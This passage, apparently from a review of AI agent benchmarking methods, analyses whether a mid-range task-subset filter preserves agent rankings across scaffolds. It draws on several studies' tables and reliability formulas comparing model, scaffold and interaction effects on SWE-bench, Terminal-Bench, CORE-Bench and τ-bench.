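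These results are consistent with Ndzomga's warning against publishing the raw average, and they show how large the error can be if someone ignores it. Ndzomga recommends ridge predictions if a leaderboard needs scores. *cua-speedrun* found a similar pattern on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on desktop computers, by leaving out each of nine agents in turn. With 32 tasks, a selection rule based on item response theory had an average error of 8.1 points, compared with about 6 for random selection and 5.1 for random selection within each difficulty level.

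The most direct challenge to the filter's rankings comes from *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026), which studied a single data-analysis agent at Meta as it changed over time. The agent's developers repeatedly tested it on 519 questions. She and Lin used 287 runs from the first 28 days to choose questions, then tested the choice on 287 runs from the next 24 days.

One of their methods skips questions whose outcome seems predictable and fills in the usual result. At its most aggressive setting, it runs only the questions that between 30 and 70 percent of the previous week's runs passed, which is Ndzomga's range. The table compares it with two methods that run about as many questions:

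| Method | Questions run | Average error | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only questions with pass rates of 30 to 70 percent | 20.3% | 7.4 points | 0.905 | 0.733 |
| Random questions | 19.3% | 2.9 points | 0.911 | 0.751 |
| One question from each of 100 levels of difficulty | 19.3% | 2.7 points | 0.930 | 0.770 |

Here the mid-range questions ranked the runs slightly worse than random questions did, and the stratified rule did best. The comparison isn't quite fair to the mid-range questions, because She and Lin chose them again every day, so runs from different days answered different questions, and the filled-in results changed too. The stratified rule also had advantages it lacked in Ndzomga's tests. It could use 287 earlier runs to estimate difficulty, and it divided the questions into 100 levels instead of ten.

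Srinivasan and Menzies compared the filter with random tasks for choosing one agent to use. They simulated a buyer who wants an affordable agent whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of the best affordable one. Their version of the filter first spends a tenth of the budget on random attempts to estimate pass rates. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, choosing a suitable agent 80 percent of the time cost $655 with this filter and $756 with random tasks. On CORE-Bench Hard, the filter cost more, at $1,529 against $1,292.

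Successive halving was cheaper than both, at $354 and $744. It tries every agent on a few tasks, drops the worse half, and repeats this with more spending on the remaining agents until one is left. These figures are for a buyer who knows the cost of each attempt in advance. When the costs were unknown, successive halving was cheapest on only four of the seven benchmarks, and the filter was cheapest on SciCode, where any affordable agent counted as a good choice.

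*MemRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for risky behavior in long-running agents, raises a different objection to judging subsets by rank alone. A subset can keep agents in the right order and still omit whole types of risk or fail to identify the most dangerous models. The mid-range filter is especially prone to this because it would drop any failure that fewer than 30 percent of agents exhibit.

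## Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

Holding out a whole scaffold instead of one agent barely worsened the mid-range filter's rankings. In an appendix, Ndzomga offers a theory of why the order of agents is so stable. If the theory is right, rankings should also remain stable in future scaffolds.

### The argument that order is preserved

Let x be an agent's average on the chosen tasks and y its full score. Ndzomga relates them by

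y = αx + β + ε

Here α stretches or shrinks the differences between agents, β moves all of them up or down together, and ε is the error left over for each agent. The argument has three premises:

1. Agents with higher averages on the chosen tasks have higher full scores, so α is positive.
2. A new scaffold may change α and β, but it changes them for all models alike, so the models keep their order.
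3. The leftover errors are smaller than the gaps between agents.

If all three hold, ranking agents by x also ranks them by y, whatever α and β are. Predicting y itself is harder. Suppose the training agents follow y = 10 + 0.4x, but agents in a new scaffold follow y = 5 + 0.3x. Two agents in the new scaffold with subset averages of 60% and 40% have predicted scores of 34% and 26%. Their actual scores are 23% and 17%, so the predictions are 11 and 9 points too high but in the right order.

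Ndzomga writes that score prediction needs α close to 1 and β close to 0. This is true only of the raw average, because ridge regression can learn other values.

### When the dropped tasks change the order

Counting tasks is an easy way to check the premise that subset averages rise with full scores. In any scaffold, if one agent solves three more of the chosen tasks than another, the second can overtake it on the full benchmark only by solving at least four more of the dropped tasks than the first.

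On CORE-Bench Hard, fewer than 30% of agents solve each of the 30 dropped tasks, so agents usually differ little on them. A scaffold with a new tool could change that. Suppose an agent with the tool solves 6 of the 15 chosen tasks and 10 of the dropped ones, for a full score of 36%. An agent without it solves 9 chosen tasks and 1 dropped one, for 22%. The agent without the tool would then rank higher on the chosen tasks, despite its lower full score.

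Scaffolds seem to differ in which tasks they help with. In a joint analysis of nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84 percent probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. They also note that a scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its score.

### Scaffolds that reorder models or hide their differences

The four Claude models on CORE-Bench Hard change order when the scaffold changes from CORE-Agent to Claude Code. The best-fit line from their CORE-Agent scores to their Claude Code scores has a slope of −0.09, so α is slightly negative. Without Opus 4.1, the slope is 2.3 and the other three models keep their order. Four models with one run each are weak evidence, but they show how one model can turn a positive slope negative.

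A scaffold can also make α zero. In the benchmark studied by Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. In the standard scaffold, the software itself retries failed requests, removes duplicates and submits the records. Seven models submitted identical data and tied. When the models had to do these steps themselves on a task with duplicates, four retrieved every record correctly, GPT-4o averaged 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other two scored zero. The tied scores could not have predicted this order.

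Ndzomga suggests two reasons why such cases don't disrupt the rankings overall. It is hard to build a scaffold that lifts a weak model above a much stronger one, and scaffolds tuned to one family of models may be too few to affect the average much. Ndzomga's data can't show which reason matters more. Neither reason applies when a company is choosing between two models of similar strength and one runs in a scaffold that its developer tuned for it.

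### Errors compared with gaps

For two agents, the difference in full scores is α times the difference in their subset averages, plus the difference in their leftover errors. Suppose α is 0.4 and the errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 2 points:

| Lead on the chosen tasks | Expected lead in full score | Chance that the order is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 1 point | 36% |
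| 10 points | 4 points | 8% |
| 30 points | 12 points | about 1 in 90,000 |

The premise that errors are smaller than the gaps between agents therefore holds when the agents' scores are far apart and fails when they are close. At the top of a mature leaderboard, nearly all neighboring agents have close scores. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The top 30 are within 8.8 points of one another, and the median gap between neighbors is 0.2 points, or one task out of 500. Even with all 500 tasks, McNemar's test found no significant difference within any of the 29 neighboring pairs. On the original SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and scores from 0.2% to 52.6%, it found a significant difference in 14 of 23 neighboring pairs.

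Liu and colleagues also calculated KR-20, a measure of how consistently a set of tasks distinguishes strong agents from weak ones. It was 0.994 for all 134 submissions, 0.722 for the top twenty and 0.475 for the top ten.

### Errors over several shifts

Ndzomga extends the theory to later agents by treating the passage of time as a series of shifts. Each new scaffold distorts the scores a little but roughly keeps their order, so the combined distortion should roughly keep it too. If every shift kept the order exactly, any number of shifts would also keep it, but when each shift keeps it only roughly, the errors add up.

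Suppose one agent leads another by 4 points, and each shift adds an independent error to each agent's score with a standard deviation of 2 points. The chance that the order is wrong is 8 percent after one shift, 24 percent after four and 32 percent after nine. Errors that always favor the same agent add up faster. If an agent leads by 5 points and each shift favors its rival by 2, the rival is ahead after the third shift.

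A chain of shifts is also an odd picture of a leaderboard, because each agent runs in only one scaffold. It is more realistic to give each scaffold its own α and β. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are in the subset. Agents in scaffold X solve 20 percent of the other tasks, while agents in scaffold Y solve 40 percent because Y has a better tool for them. The full score is then 10 points plus half the subset average in X, and 20 points plus half the subset average in Y:

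| Agent | Average on chosen tasks | Full score |
|---|---|---|
| AX | 60% | 40% |
| AY | 56% | 48% |
| BX | 50% | 35% |
| BY | 46% | 43% |

Model A beats model B in both scaffolds, on the subset and on the full benchmark, so τ within each scaffold is 1. But three of the four pairs from different scaffolds are in the wrong order on the subset, so τ over all six pairs is 0. A leave-one-scaffold-out test that ranks only the agents in the held-out scaffold would not detect any of these errors.

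Ndzomga also defends rankings because scaffolds bias scores, whereas shifting or stretching the scale doesn't change the rankings. This argument holds only if the same change applies to every agent being ranked.

The results suggest that such offsets are small on Terminal-Bench. The leave-one-agent-out test ranked all 101 agents together, across 23 scaffolds, and the filter's ρ was 0.986. Large offsets between the main scaffolds would have made such a high ρ impossible. The other benchmarks have only two scaffolds each, so they provide much less evidence.

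### Which scaffold the subset results come from

In the theory, the subset average x comes from earlier scaffolds and y from the new one. In the experiment, both come from the new scaffold, because the researcher looks up the held-out agent's own results on the chosen tasks. Ndzomga writes that leave-one-scaffold-out directly measures the combined effect of the subset and the new scaffold, but it doesn't measure whether models keep their order when they change scaffolds.

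In the theory, the prediction for Claude Opus 4.1 in Claude Code comes from its results in CORE-Agent, where it was the best of the four Claude models. In the experiment, the prediction comes from its results on about 15 tasks in Claude Code, and those results already reflect whatever made it do badly there. The subset can therefore rank it correctly even though the order of the models changed between scaffolds.

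The high ρ is therefore not evidence that a ranking from an older scaffold can replace running new agents on the subset.

In a test much closer to the theory, Bulut removed every Terminus 2 run from the Terminal-Bench data, estimated each model's ability from its runs in other scaffolds, and compared that estimate with the model's ability in Terminus 2. For the 25 models with both estimates, the correlation was 0.95 and Spearman's ρ was 0.93, so here the order of models in familiar scaffolds did predict their order in another one. Terminus 2 comes from the benchmark's own team, so it probably doesn't favor any particular model. Holding out a scaffold from a model developer would be a harder test.

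### Evidence that model and scaffold abilities add

If an agent's log-odds of success are the sum of a model ability and a scaffold ability, the models rank in the same order under every scaffold. Testing this additive formula therefore tests the premise that model rankings stay the same under a new scaffold.

Ge and colleagues compared the sum with other ways of combining the two abilities, by predicting scattered missing results on SWE-bench Verified:

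| How the two abilities combine | AUC |
|---|---|
| Sum | 0.939 |
| Sum, with some models more sensitive to the scaffold | 0.939 |
| The larger of the two | 0.937 |
| The smaller of the two | 0.937 |
| Product | 0.933 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.815 |

They chose the sum, but this test can barely distinguish it from the alternatives. Using only the larger ability assumes that a good model makes up for a bad scaffold, and using only the smaller assumes that it can't, yet both come within 0.002 of the sum. Most models on SWE-bench Verified appear in only one scaffold, so almost any formula can give each agent about the right ability.

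Ge and colleagues also fitted ordinary item response theory, which gives every agent its own ability and so allows for any interaction between model and scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where many models appear in several scaffolds, it predicted missing results no better than the sum of separate model and scaffold abilities did.

### How much of the variation belongs to each part

Bulut added a third part to the formula, a separate effect for each pairing of a model and a scaffold, and estimated how much of the variation in agents' abilities comes from each part:

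| Data | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, one disclosed model | 109 | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, crossed runs only | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, crossed runs only | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

In the crossed runs, where every model was run with at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models, the model accounts for 81 to 91 percent of the variation, the scaffold for 5 to 14 percent, and the pairing of the two for 4 to 5 percent.

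The 38 percent for scaffolds in the full SWE-bench data is much less trustworthy, because that data has many agents whose model and scaffold each appear nowhere else. When such an agent performs far better than average, we can't tell from its results whether the model or the scaffold is responsible. The statistical method has to divide the effect between them using its assumptions about how much models and scaffolds vary in general.

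The crossed SWE-bench data cover only 10 models and 10 scaffolds. The 95% intervals are 54 to 93 percent for the model, 2 to 39 percent for the scaffold and 2 to 14 percent for the pairing. The intervals for all the Terminal-Bench runs are much narrower, at 82 to 93 percent for the model, 4 to 14 percent for the scaffold and 2 to 6 percent for the pairing.

Bulut then tested whether the pairing effect could be zero by fitting the data with and without it. On both benchmarks, the fit was far worse without it (p < 0.001), so abilities don't simply add. But this test would also reject the additive formula if two runs differed only through luck or an unrecorded change of version, because the pairing effect absorbs those differences. Bad data can also cause a rejection. Leaving in two SWE-bench runs with faulty result files would have increased the pairing variance more than fivefold.

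If abilities are normally distributed, these estimates imply that switching between two scaffolds would reverse the order of roughly 9 percent of model pairs on Terminal-Bench and 11 percent in the crossed SWE-bench data. Bulut found 15 cases on SWE-bench in which two models had both been run in the same two scaffolds. The order reversed in two of them (13 percent), and the gaps between the models were small both times.

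By the same calculation, the ranking of scaffolds is much less stable than the ranking of models. Scaffolds differ from one another much less than models do, so the same interaction between model and scaffold reverses their order more easily. Switching from one model to another would change which of two scaffolds is better about a quarter of the time.

### Reversed scaffold orders on SWE-bench

Liu and colleagues found such reversals. They reconstructed the model and scaffold behind 61 submissions and looked for cases in which two models had both run in the same two scaffolds. For each case, they tested whether one scaffold's lead over the other changed between the two models. Of the nine cases they could test, six showed a significant change after correction for multiple tests.

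One scaffold's lead over another can change with the model without reversing their order. The software company EPAM's agent beat SWE-agent by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 51 with Claude Sonnet 4. But its order relative to two other scaffolds, Agentless and AutoCodeRover, reversed between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with the lead changing by 75.5 tasks in one case and 83 in the other. Liu and colleagues conclude that no fixed correction for each scaffold can recover a ranking of models from these submissions.

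Bulut reports the scores behind the reversals. With GPT-4o, EPAM's agent solved 26% of the tasks, against 38% to 39% for the other two scaffolds. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EPAM's agent averaged 53%, Claude's best result in the crossed data. The change was 75.5 tasks, so EPAM's agent led Agentless by only about 15 tasks with Claude.

That small lead depends on averaging three EPAM submissions with Claude, which solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. If only the lowest were counted, EPAM's agent would have trailed both scaffolds with both models, and there would be no reversal. Liu and colleagues estimated uncertainty by resampling the tasks, which doesn't account for differences between repeated submissions. They also repeated the tests with the best submission for each pairing, and five of the nine remained significant.

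The reversals are also in the ranking of scaffolds, while Ndzomga's theory is about the ranking of models. The best scaffold depended on the model, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o in both EPAM's agent and Agentless, where it solved about half the tasks according to the same figures.

Liu and colleagues also fitted an additive formula to the scores of 20 pairings and got an R² of 0.989. The formula needs 16 fitted numbers to cover 10 scaffolds and 7 models, so with only 20 scores, the high R² is weaker support for adding the two abilities than it appears. Adjusting for the number of fitted values lowers R² to about 0.95.

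### Three models in four scaffolds on τ-bench

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues avoided the problem of teams choosing models and scaffolds together by running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o in all four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's score by as much as 26.7 points. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in the act scaffold and came last in the react scaffold.

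The experiment is too small to show that the models' ranking really changed. Each model tried 15 tasks once in each scaffold, so 26.7 points is four tasks. If an agent solves half its tasks on average, its score on 15 tasks has a standard deviation of about 13 points from chance alone. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Zhang, Motaali and colleagues present the results only as estimates.

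They also report that the scaffold explained 2.9 percent of the variation in results and the model 0.8 percent. They interpret only the order of these shares, but even the order is doubtful. If all 180 results were coin tosses, the expected shares would fall in the same order, with 1.7 percent for the four scaffolds and 1.1 percent for the three models.

### Ranking agents and ranking models

Much of the conflict between these studies disappears once we separate ranking agents from ranking models. Suppose model A scores 70% in scaffold X and 40% in scaffold Y, while model B scores 50% in X and 60% in Y. The four agents, each a model paired with a scaffold, have a clear order, and a good task subset could reproduce it perfectly. But both models average 55% and each wins in one scaffold, so neither model is reliably better.

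Hardy and colleagues found that rankings of agents were highly reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of the underlying models, meant to hold for other scaffolds and tasks of the same kind, had a reliability of only 0.148 to 0.841 on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

They also estimated how well two scaffolds agree on the order of models when both run the same models on the same tasks. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. Ndzomga's filter still had a ρ of 0.909 on Online Mind2Web with a scaffold held out. Both results can be right because the filter ranked agents by their own results in the held-out scaffold, not by their models' ranks in the other scaffold.

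CORE-Bench Hard has the highest agreement between scaffolds of the nine benchmarks, even though Claude Opus 4.1 did much worse in Claude Code than its rivals. The estimate covers 34 models in three scaffolds, so one exception has a limited effect on it.

The estimates for individual benchmarks are rough. The 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577 for Online Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. Each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and on some benchmarks few models ran in more than one. Going by the published counts, only two models ran in both scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified Mini, and only one did on USACO.

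### Why more tasks can't replace more scaffolds

Hardy and colleagues divide the variation in results into these parts, all measured in log-odds:

| Symbol | Source of variation |
|---|---|
| M | models that are better in general |
| S | scaffolds that are better in general |
| I | models that suit particular scaffolds |
| D | models that suit particular tasks |
| F | scaffolds that suit particular tasks |
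| E | remaining noise in a single result |

If every model runs on the same t tasks in the same s scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is

M / (M + D/t + I/s + E/(ts))

When all models run in the same scaffold, S doesn't affect their ranking because it helps every model equally. On most public leaderboards, models run in different scaffolds, so S can change their order.

For a ranking of agents, the reliability is

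(M + S + I) / (M + S + I + (D + F + E)/t)

The interaction I counts as noise in a ranking of models but as signal in a ranking of agents. A model that does unusually well in one scaffold makes a good agent with that scaffold, but it may do worse in others.

Adding tasks reduces every source of noise except I/s. Even with infinitely many tasks, the reliability of the model ranking can't exceed M / (M + I/s). To see the effect, take M = 1, S = 0.5, I = 1, D = 0.5, F = 0.5 and E = 3.29, the noise in Hardy and colleagues' model. The other values are made up:

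| Tasks | Scaffolds | Attempts per model | Reliability for models | Reliability for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

If each model gets 100 attempts, running 25 tasks in each of four scaffolds ranks the models much better than using all 100 attempts in one scaffold, but ranks the agents slightly worse. Running 1,000 tasks in each of two scaffolds takes twenty times as many attempts and still ranks the models less reliably than the four-scaffold design.

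Hardy and colleagues estimate that, on the real benchmarks, unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of the model ranking by at most about 0.10. On Online Mind2Web, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. These figures appear to assume a single scaffold, since they nearly match the agreement of 0.151 between two scaffolds, and the two formulas are almost the same when s is 1. If so, I is about 5.5 times M, a second scaffold would raise the limit on reliability from 0.15 to about 0.27, and reaching 0.75 would take about 17 scaffolds.

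Adding tasks helps to rank agents, but separating nearly equal agents can take a very large number. Liu and colleagues estimate that separating a typical pair of adjacent agents at the top of SWE-bench Verified would take about 26,000 tasks like the current ones. About 900 might be enough if the new tasks more often favored the same agent.

To rank models across many kinds of work, Hardy and colleagues recommend running a few tasks from each of several benchmarks. With the same total number of tasks, they project a reliability of 0.75 from nine benchmarks and about 0.44 from one. Running about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost roughly $8,100, compared with more than $47,000 for all the tasks. Using more benchmarks averages out models' strengths on particular benchmarks, but only using more scaffolds averages out a model's general fit with particular scaffolds.

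### The disagreements that remain

Like Hardy and colleagues, Bulut estimates how consistently models rank across scaffolds, so separating agents from models does not reconcile their results. With very many tasks, Hardy and colleagues' measure of agreement is M / (M + I). Bulut's estimates give 0.96 for Terminal-Bench and 0.94 for the crossed SWE-bench runs, both higher than the values for all nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Bulut counts luck and unrecorded version changes as part of the interaction, which lowers the agreement, so they can't explain the higher values.

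Part of the difference may come from how much the models vary. Bulut's estimates for Terminal-Bench are 2.40 for M and 0.10 for I. If the models were more alike and M was also 0.10, the same interaction would give an agreement of 0.50. Hardy and colleagues warn that testing closely matched models lowers reliability even if the benchmark is well designed. The leading models on any leaderboard are closely matched, so high agreement over all models doesn't mean that the same model comes first under every scaffold.

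The choice of scaffolds could also matter. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard usually pairs a general-purpose scaffold with one written for the benchmark, and these two may differ more than most scaffolds do. On public leaderboards, teams choose which agents to submit and are likely to leave out models that work badly in their scaffold. Those missing pairings would show the largest interactions, so Bulut's 4 to 5 percent could be too low for someone who puts an arbitrary model into an arbitrary scaffold.
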